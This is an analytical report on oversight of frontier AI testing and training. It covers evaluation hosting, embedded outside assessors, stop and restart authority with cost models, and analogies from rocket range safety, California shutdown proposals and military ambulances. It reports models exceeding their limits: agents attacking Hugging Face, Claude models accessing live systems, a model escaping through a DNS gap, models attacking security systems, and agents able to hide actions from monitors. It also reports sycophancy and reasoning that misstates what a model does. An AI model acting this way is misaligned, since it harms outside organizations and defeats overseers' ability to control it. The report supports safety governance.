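Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But a page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the on-call staff saw no need to do that on June 27.

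It is hard to say which team was responsible. OpenAI has promised to say which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and who can pause the work, isolate systems and approve their return to service. This suggests it had not assigned those powers clearly enough before. METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, could not settle the matter because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Almost everything the public knows about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

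If a safety team had controlled the evaluation environment, the same people would have received the observation in May, the alert in June and the request to resume in July, and they would have had a better chance of connecting the three. But they would also have needed to recognize what a security alert and a compromised server meant.

### Anthropic's tests in a contractor's environment

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside contractor and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' live systems. Anthropic had the transcripts but apparently did not recognize the incidents until it searched for them.

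According to an ITPro headline, "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own environment, so this OpenAI incident is presumably a different one. If the headline is right, using a specialist contractor also concentrated the risk, because one firm's mistakes affected three developers.

In August Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This was a reasonable precaution, but a developer learns less about what its newest models can do while such tests are suspended.

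### Who should host dangerous tests

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop. This complicates the case for giving a safety team control of the evaluation systems, because its members may be very good at judging what a model is trying to do but have little experience running servers that a capable attacker is trying to break out of.

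An earlier case shows how much the two skills depend on each other. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents found two flaws, and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Specialists in ordinary software flaws might well have stopped there. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

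Larch could build these skills inside its safety team. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. The team would also need people to repair software, manage permissions and investigate intrusions. A large developer can afford this, but the team would compete with the security department for scarce staff. If a model escaped, the safety team would also have to investigate its own mistake.

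A security team already has most of these people. It can isolate the test machines from the rest of the company, and its managers usually have no stake in a product launch. But it may focus on the compromised server and overlook the model's behavior, as OpenAI's responders seem to have done in early July. It also has a reason to make the environment more secure by cutting off tools and connections that the test needs, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

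Outside hosting keeps dangerous tests away from the developer's own network, and a good contractor may have more practice than either internal team. But the developer has to trust the contractor with an unreleased model, or at least with a connection to it. Each may also assume that the other is watching the tests. The contract needs to name the person who reads the alerts, and the developer needs to do its own check of the network boundary.

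The best arrangement for Larch is probably to split the work between the security and safety teams. The security team would host the machines and control the network. The safety team would hold the questions, graders and logs, and decide which checkpoint to test and how many attempts to make. Either team could stop a test, and both would have to agree before it resumed. One named person would have to receive every alert and explain in writing what it meant, so that a warning could not stay within one team for weeks.

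The safety team still depends on its host. If the security team refuses a connection that the test needs, the head of safety should be able to report the result as incomplete, and the chief executive should not be able to treat it as a pass.

### What outside assessors may see

Developers have also begun to let outsiders work inside these systems. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring, and OpenAI gave them access to code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently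 disclose what it had redacted.

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on ITPro, Mother Jones and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects the announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limit |
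|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
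| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after initial training | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI must approve all of these in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The most detailed published terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they may run queries on intermediate checkpoints and see code, data and RL results, including the models' available reasoning and the rewards the models received. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons,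 but not merely because it is unfavorable.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. These terms are better than the summer's. The rule for conversations is stricter, because Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

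METR will set its own priorities within the run it has access to. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring. Goodfire's work on debugging and monitoring may make OpenAI's models safer, but Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and it does not seem to be a check on the company.

Several researchers said the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

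Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired, made a similar criticism. He had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR reported that he called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team.

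OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Developers also worry that an evaluator could take secrets to a rival, which explains some of the restrictions.

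The limits on conversations matter most when an assessor is trying to establish who was responsible. Checkpoints and training records can show an assessor what a model did. But the assessor would have to ask the people on call why nobody stopped a test in June, and would probably want to read the messages they sent one another at the time. OpenAI controls these sources most tightly. The company could fix this fairly easily by letting assessors interview anyone involved in an incident without a manager's approval, while still protecting technical secrets in what the assessors publish.

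### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long a model takes to build and how long it takes to check, which would show whether checking is keeping up with building. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check covers an independent review, with its scope fixed in advance, of what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

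Suppose Larch finishes a new generation every 60 days, and its only review team needs 80 days to review each one. If the team starts on the first generation as soon as it is ready, the second waits 20 days and the third waits 40. By the time the team starts on the fourth, the fifth is already finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog review debt, meaning that a developer trains or releases the next model before anyone has properly assessed what was uncertain about the last one.

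They do not claim that checking must be faster than building. A second review team would solve Larch's problem even if each review still took 80 days. Neither figure measures safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The decision to wait would therefore depend on the developer's published rule about what reviewers must finish first, not on the ratio between the two figures.

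A developer could manipulate either figure, by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that a team finishes it in a week. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to time both periods, using original logs and timestamps, and to record the building time in stages. Until a supervisor exists, the developer would do the timing itself and disclose that. An independent body would decide what counts as a complete review.

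The two figures would not have shown the problem in July 2026, because the prototype was never planned for release. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the narrower lesson from that case that a developer should also record how long it takes to understand a warning.

Splitting the time to check into waiting and working would also help. If Larch's review took 80 days, including 30 spent waiting for a checkpoint, a test environment or processors, hiring more reviewers would do little to shorten the wait. The research and infrastructure groups would have to hand over these resources sooner, or let the safety team hold them.

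## Stopping a training run or withdrawing a model

Detecting a danger early only helps if somebody then stops the work. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model in an environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. While trying to answer a research question, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

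### From alarm to restart

Stopping AI work takes six steps. A signal arrives, such as an alert from monitoring software. Somebody judges whether it is real, and somebody with the authority orders a stop. A technical action ends the activity, somebody confirms that it has ended, and later somebody decides whether the work may restart. A company can give each step to a different person or program.

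On September 20 the signal came quickly, but the technical action failed. Confirmation was probably weak too, since anyone who checked a few minutes later would have found the run still going. A company can reduce this risk by regularly practicing shutdowns on real training runs, though each drill uses some computing time.

OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but researchers have found that this reasoning does not always accurately describe what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

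Alarms raised by people can also travel slowly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards for a hypothetical US government program to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. She cites as a precedent CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also recommends that staff report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require a pause, so that nobody first hears of a problem when the pause is already due.

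Problems arise when the person who judges that a run should stop lacks the authority to stop it. An engineer on call at night may be sure that an agent is misbehaving but lack permission to end a run that costs $125,000 an hour. If she has to wake a vice president for approval, the vice president makes the same judgment again with less information.

### Halting, cutting off, rolling back and withdrawing

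Halting a training run is usually the simplest kind of stop. An engineer tells the scheduler to end the run, which can later resume from its last checkpoint. However, the checkpoint contains everything the model had learned by then, including any unwanted behavior. A company can instead start again, which costs far more than a pause. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September and planned a new run with additional alignment improvements.

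A developer can also leave a model running but cut its access to networks, passwords or users. This suits an agent under suspicion, because investigators can keep watching it. It is also a quick way to end internal deployment. But it does little about software an agent has already left running on somebody else's machines.

Rolling back a release means replacing the new version of a model with the previous one. This causes little disruption if the developer has kept the old version and has enough processors to serve it, because customers still have a working product. A rollback does not help if the old version has the same fault.

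Withdrawing a model that has no close substitute is the hardest kind of stop. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to safety. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A safety team that wants to withdraw a popular model should expect at least as much resistance, particularly if customers cannot see the danger. Businesses that have built products on the model have even more to lose. A developer can make withdrawal less disruptive by keeping a well-tested older model ready and asking large customers to check that their products work with it.

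### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose an alarm goes off during a training run at Larch. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, and L the loss if a real emergency runs its course. Let r be the part of that loss that a stop would avoid, and C the cost of stopping. A stop avoids an expected loss of p × r × L, so Larch should stop when

p × r × L > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (r × L).

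The run uses 50,000 processors. At $2.50 an hour for each, a 12-hour halt costs $1.5 million. Suppose an escaped agent would do $100 million of damage, and an immediate stop would prevent 80% of it. Larch should then stop if p is above 1.9% (1.5 / 80), which means accepting about 50 false alarms to catch one real emergency.

The head of research's group loses the 12 hours, but most of the damage would fall on the rest of the company and on people outside it whose systems the agent attacked. If his group bears a tenth of L and he considers only that share, he stops the run only when p is above 19%. He can do this without being reckless, just by paying more attention to his own schedule than to losses elsewhere.

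Waiting makes this worse, because evidence and damage build up together. The table follows one alarm as Larch learns more about it.

| Time since the alarm | p | r | Expected loss avoided by stopping | Research group's tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 5% | 0.8 | $4.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 1 hour | 15% | 0.7 | $10.5 million | $1.05 million |
| 3 hours | 40% | 0.5 | $20 million | $2.0 million |
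| 6 hours | 80% | 0.2 | $16 million | $1.6 million |

Counting everyone's losses, Larch should stop the run at once, because stopping would avoid an expected $4 million in losses and cost $1.5 million. If the head of research reviews the alarm at these times, he stops the run at three hours. If the emergency is real, his delay costs $30 million, since stopping at three hours avoids only half of the damage instead of 80%. If his group bore only a twentieth of the loss, he would never stop the run. The last column would peak at $1 million, because little of the damage could still be avoided by the time he was nearly certain of the emergency.

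A safety team that bears none of C has the opposite problem, because it has reason to stop for any alarm with a probability above zero. If p is 0.5%, a stop avoids an expected loss of $0.4 million but costs Larch $1.5 million, so the company is $1.1 million worse off. If the team did this 50 times in a quarter, Larch would lose $55 million, and the team would probably soon lose its authority.

Larch can bring its heads of research and safety closer to agreement on when to stop. It could pay for stops from a central budget and give the research group its lost processor time back later, so that the head of research loses less by stopping. It could also have someone review the head of safety's unnecessary stops along with the emergencies she missed. It should not charge her budget for every false alarm, because she would then start to behave like the head of research.

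The calculation is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If L is $100 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.002%, and Larch would have to stop for almost any alarm. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small from a few odd log entries. It makes more sense to reduce C, for example by saving checkpoints more often and halting only the agents involved.

### One holder or three

Larch could also divide the authority to stop a run among the heads of research, security and safety. Suppose each head independently recognizes a real emergency with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm in a harmless case with probability 0.05.

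If any one of them can stop the run, Larch misses only the 0.8% of emergencies that all three miss (0.2³), but it stops 14.3% of harmless cases (1 − 0.95³). If all three must agree, Larch stops only 0.0125% of harmless cases (0.05³) but misses 48.8% of emergencies (1 − 0.8³). Requiring any two to agree puts both error rates between these extremes. The last column of the table assumes that one case in 1,000 is a real emergency, and that each stop costs $1.5 million and avoids $80 million in losses if the emergency is real.

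| Who can stop the run | Emergencies missed | Harmless cases stopped | Net benefit per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% | −$136 million |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | $59 million |
| All three together | 48.8% | 0.0125% | $40 million |

On these figures, the arrangement that catches the most emergencies is the worst, because under it Larch stops about 143 runs for each emergency it catches. But the ranking depends on the costs. If a stop is only a half-hour pause, it costs $62,500, and letting any one holder pause a run is almost as good as requiring two ($70 million against $71 million). Even at the full $1.5 million, letting any one holder stop a run is the best option if L is more than about $2.6 billion.

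For an ordinary training run, Larch could therefore let any of the three pause the work for half an hour and require one of the others to agree to extend the pause. A dangerous hacking test could cause much larger losses, so it would be better to let any one of them stop the test and require all three to agree before it resumes.

All of these figures depend on the three holders judging independently, which is unlikely if they report to the same chief executive. Suppose they adopt her view, which is as reliable as any of theirs, in half of all cases and judge for themselves in the other half. Each still recognizes 80% of emergencies, but when any one of them can stop the run, Larch now misses 10.4% of emergencies (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%), 13 times as many as before. If they always adopt her view, Larch misses 20%, the same as with one holder. Even without an order to keep quiet, they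 will tend to hesitate over the same alarms if she sets their budgets and has told them all how much the launch date matters.

Teams that can each order a stop will make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. Three teams waiting for that system's alerts would all miss those actions. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, which would help if the staff have seen something the monitoring missed.

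### OpenAI's paging rule

The paging rule that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 allows two delays. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to rule it out before OpenAI expects a pause. Even if everyone follows the procedure, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects the activity.

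The best feature of this rule is that an inconclusive investigation ends in a pause, so nobody has to prove danger. OpenAI is in effect assuming that the possible loss is large enough to justify stopping even when the loss is unlikely. The rule would probably have helped with the June alert before the Hugging Face attack.

Its main weakness is that it has no rule for resolving disagreements among the three teams. If any one team can pause the work, the arrangement resembles the top row of Larch's table, and if all three must agree, it resembles the bottom row. The research team also has the most to lose from a pause, which gives it a reason to conclude that the alert is false.

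It was also unclear at first how much of this OpenAI had automated. Fortune (2026) described an automatic pause in early September, whereas OpenAI's announcement leaves the pause to the teams. By September 20 the company had some kind of automatic shutdown, since that was what failed. Anthropic has a similar tool that acts before anyone investigates. Fortune reports that it scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending one task by mistake loses little work, so it makes sense to act before investigating. Halting a run on 50,000 processors by mistake is a bigger loss, though often still small compared with the damage an escaped agent could do.

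OpenAI's customers can restart some paused tasks themselves. If the monitoring pauses a task Astra is doing in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding product, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. When a customer's own software is calling the model, the task just stops.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI also paused work several times between July and October, on a much larger scale, as the table shows. On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

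| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before restarting | Who decided on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Reviewed each workload | Undisclosed |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Strengthened research environments and extended monitoring | Undisclosed |
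| From August 7 | Astra work below the new security standard | Moved each workload to an environment that met the standard | Undisclosed |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Put new safety and security requirements in place | Undisclosed |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Fixed flaws, then had AI agents try to break out | No one named in press reports |

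OpenAI's announcements of August 18 and September 1 use "we" throughout and name no person, team or committee as having approved a restart. Explaining the August pause on X, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. This suggests that the company's leaders decided to pause, but it doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee had to agree before work resumed.

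The pressure to resume grows every day that machines stand idle, while people gradually forget the alarm, so it matters who decides on a restart. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both remarks imply that whoever approves a restart should not also be waiting for the model.

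OpenAI published some of its evidence. Before releasing Astra, it adapted the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack into a test to catch models that attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but it is little evidence about OpenAI's other models, and the research model escaped 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. Press reports do not establish whether the two events were connected.

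At the end of the September pause, OpenAI ran a more demanding test in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them get out of their isolated machines, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

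This was a much better basis for restarting than a promise to be careful, but OpenAI designed the test, graded it and acted on the result. METR and Redwood reported separate weaknesses on October 22, and OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Hastings-Woodhouse's imagined program would require an affirmative safety case before each new stage, meaning an argument with evidence that the work is safe enough. It would also give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions. Under such a program, somebody other than the teams waiting to train would have examined OpenAI's October results first.

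### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback was of a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Beforehand, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it weighed a vague concern against good results and went ahead. In an account published the following week, the company called this the wrong decision.

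By Sunday, two days after the release, user complaints had made the problem obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI had a good older version and customers wanted it back. Blocking the update would still have been better, since a delay of a week or two would have hurt OpenAI very little. Instead, the update reached an enormous number of people over a weekend, and some of them may have taken bad advice from a model that agreed with them. The testers had noticed the signal but had no authority to act on it. If one of them could have held the release until somebody designed a test for the behavior, the company would probably have caught the fault. OpenAI later said it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch.

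In the 2026 pauses, by contrast, customers had no product to complain about. OpenAI had to stop its own research based on internal alerts, and its researchers felt the disruption immediately. Stopping research this way is harder than a rollback and depends more on who has the authority to do it.

### Range safety at rocket launches

Rocket launches have a long record of being stopped by someone outside the operating team. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, the military runs the range, which includes the launch area, the stretch of ocean that rockets fly over and the tracking equipment. Rockets traditionally carried explosive charges that a range safety officer, who worked for the range rather than the launch team, could set off by radio.

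Before each flight, analysts worked out where debris could fall and drew limits to protect populated areas. The launch team knew these limits and had to accept them to fly. During the flight, the officer watched where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If that landing point was about to cross a limit, the officer sent the destruct command without asking the launch team.

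In Larch's terms, this officer bears almost none of C, because the rocket and its cargo belong to someone else, so we would expect him to stop too many flights. The written limits prevent this because he compares the rocket's position with a set line instead of deciding for himself how much danger is acceptable. He also has his own tracking data, so the launch team cannot persuade him that all is well. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew, its two booster rockets flew on out of control. The range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

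Strict rules still produce false alarms. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, launched from New Zealand, after about four minutes because they had lost its tracking data. The rocket had been flying normally, and the company later traced the data loss to a contractor's badly configured ground equipment. The officials were right to follow the rule, because they could not know at the time that the rocket was flying normally.

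Onboard computers have since largely taken over this job. In February 2017 SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from Florida, the first launch from that range to use an automatic system as the main means of destroying the rocket. The computers compare the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers load before launch, and fire the charges if the rocket crosses one. The system reacts faster than a person and does not depend on a radio link. Range officials keep their authority, but they exercise it before the flight, when they must approve the limits.

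An automatic stop can still fail. When SpaceX first launched Starship in April 2023, the automatic destruct system fired its charges, but the damaged rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the next flight. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September 2026 was a similar fault. Both cases are a reason to test the shutdown mechanism separately from the alarm.

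The comparison between rocket range safety and AI works best when engineers can define a clear boundary in advance. If an agent connects to a forbidden network, a program can cut it off in less than a second. But people have to interpret and debate test results to decide whether a model has become too good at hacking to stay in use. Rocket launches also offer no guidance on restarts, since nobody restarts a destroyed rocket. An AI developer can resume a halted run the same afternoon, so an outside officer who could only stop the work would have much less power than a range safety officer.

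### California's proposed shutdown orders

California may give the state this kind of authority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026, Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). His order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

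California published detailed recommendations on November 16. They would let officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the danger had passed. The California Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The state would act only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

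Developers would also have to work out containment procedures with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These preparations may be the most useful part of the proposal, because they would improve every stop, including those a company orders itself. The state concedes that models already running on outside servers would be difficult to disable.

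The state would often learn of an emergency too late to stop it. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The proposal would cut the 15 days to 48 hours, Al Bayan reports. But the September run lasted less than three hours after the alert, and in July OpenAI did not realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. No state official could have ordered a stop in time in either case. A state order would be more useful against a company that knew about a danger and continued anyway, or one that wanted to restart too soon.

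California also has the incentives of a range safety officer, because its residents would suffer much of the loss from a catastrophe, while the developer and its customers would pay for the shutdown. Court review and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure would discourage officials from ordering shutdowns too often, but the requirement for compelling evidence may lead them to order too few. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a shutdown would avoid half of that, and withdrawing the model would cost $1 billion. By Larch's rule, the state should act if the probability of catastrophe is 2%, but few judges would consider that compelling. It makes sense to hold a government to a stricter standard, since officials can be wrong about the technology or abuse their power, but the developer then has to act much earlier than the state.

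Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that California's proposal and similar ones in Congress leave the trigger undefined. Unlike the line on a map that a range safety officer uses, "serious risk" could mean different things to a regulator, a developer and a judge, who might have hours to decide. The state could reduce disagreement by publishing examples in advance, such as an agent that keeps running after its developer has tried to shut it down. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a separate ballot proposal would give the power to a new commission, which could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plans to expand its AI's capabilities.

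By December 2, California had not enacted the recommendations. Newsom had asked lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he left office, and four lawmakers had drafted bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He planned an executive order to let state agencies start preparing. A special session would allow the laws to take effect immediately, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely to decide whether to call one. Becerra had said in November that he wanted to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

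## Ambulances and medical helicopters under medical command

Shutdown orders are for emergencies, but most of the disputes at Larch are about the everyday use of machines that can serve several purposes. Armies have long had similar disputes about transport. A wagon or a helicopter can carry ammunition, baggage or wounded men, and the officer who assigns it is usually trying to win a battle. The US military has tried putting medical transport under medical direction. More recently, it left the helicopters under non-medical commanders but set a strict time limit for rescues.

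### Letterman's order of August 1862

In June 1862, during the American Civil War, Major General George McClellan appointed the surgeon Jonathan Letterman as medical director of the Army of the Potomac, the Union's main army in Virginia, according to HistoryNet. Letterman's report, reproduced in History of War's *Official Records of the Rebellion*, describes the ambulance service he inherited. Medical officers shared charge of the ambulances with quartermasters, the officers who supply an army's transport, tents and clothing. Nobody took much care of the vehicles, and the army could not depend on them in battle or on the march. Some regiments used theirs for baggage and personal needs, the Mütter Museum notes, and some had plenty while others had none. Although the two groups shared custody of the ambulances, neither had to answer for these problems.

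Letterman did not want surgeons looking after horses and harness, and surgeons are busiest during a battle, when ambulances most need supervision. General Orders No. 147, which McClellan's headquarters issued on August 2, therefore created an ambulance corps under ordinary military officers. A captain commanded all the ambulances in each army corps (a force of several divisions), with lieutenants below him for the divisions and brigades and a sergeant for each regiment. The captain took his orders from the army corps's medical director, who decided before and during a battle where the ambulances should go and where they should take the wounded.

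Quartermasters had to hand over their ambulances, carts, horses and harness at once. Each regiment was to have three ambulances and a cart, and each ambulance a driver, two other men and two stretchers. The crews drilled in lifting and carrying, including which foot each stretcher bearer stepped off with. Nobody else was allowed to carry wounded men from the field. On the march, the ambulances traveled ahead of all the other wagons.

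The order was strictest about misuse of the ambulances. In camp, crews could use them for carrying the sick and fetching medical supplies "and for nothing else". An officer who found baggage in an ambulance had to take it out and, if the regiment's wagons had no room for it, leave it on the road. If a superior tried to stop him, he reported this to the medical director, and the army corps commander then had to arrest the superior for trial. Only army headquarters could take the horses for other work or remove a man from the ambulance corps, so a lieutenant could refuse a colonel without risking his post.

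| Matter | Before August 1862 | Under Letterman's order |
|---|---|---|
| Daily command | Medical officers and quartermasters | Ambulance officers, directed by the medical director |
| Care of animals and vehicles | Medical officers and quartermasters | Ambulance officers, with their own blacksmiths and saddlers |
| Use in practice or by rule | Wounded men, but also baggage and personal needs | The sick and wounded, and medical supplies |
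| Purchase of vehicles and animals | Quartermaster's Department | Quartermaster's Department |
| Final authority | Army commander | Army commander |

The Quartermaster's Department still bought the ambulances, so Letterman could protect the ones he had but could not get more by himself. He wrote that the army had neither the right kind nor the right number of ambulances, and that it received only some of those it had requested.

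### Second Bull Run and Antietam

The usual evidence for the reform is a comparison of two battles fought less than three weeks apart. John Pope's Union army lost the three-day Second Battle of Bull Run, in Virginia, which ended on August 30 and left more than 8,000 Union soldiers wounded. On September 7 the Army's surgeon general, William Hammond, told the secretary of war that 600 wounded men were still lying on the field. He blamed a shortage of ambulances, drunken and incompetent drivers, and the lack of a proper system. At Antietam, in Maryland, on September 17, the Union had about 9,500 wounded. By most accounts, ambulance crews had brought in nearly all the men they could reach by the end of the next day.

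The difference is large, but the order was not the only thing that had changed. At Second Bull Run, Pope's army had to retreat and leave its wounded behind, while at Antietam the Union held much of the battlefield and the Confederates withdrew the following night. Montgomery Meigs (1862), the Union's quartermaster general, argued in a letter defending his department that the men at Second Bull Run suffered for so long mainly because the enemy drove the army off and captured most of its ambulances. The Confederates then used Union vehicles to clear their own wounded quickly.

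Medical supplies differed too. Letterman complained in *Official Records of the Rebellion* that when the Army of the Potomac sailed north in August, colonels and regimental quartermasters left a large part of its medical supplies behind, in some cases over their surgeons' protests. Some of these troops then fought under Pope. At Antietam, surgeons could work in barns and houses close to the fighting. A wounded man's chances depended on all these conditions as well as on who commanded the ambulance.

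The new system was hardly in place at Antietam. Printed copies of the order had reached the troops only a few days before they left camp, and Letterman wrote that the system was first properly put into operation at Fredericksburg, in December. Three of the six Union corps at Antietam had not belonged to McClellan's army when he issued the order. Letterman's personal direction and the parts of the system he had set up may have helped clear the field quickly, but the quick clearance is little evidence of how well the full order worked.

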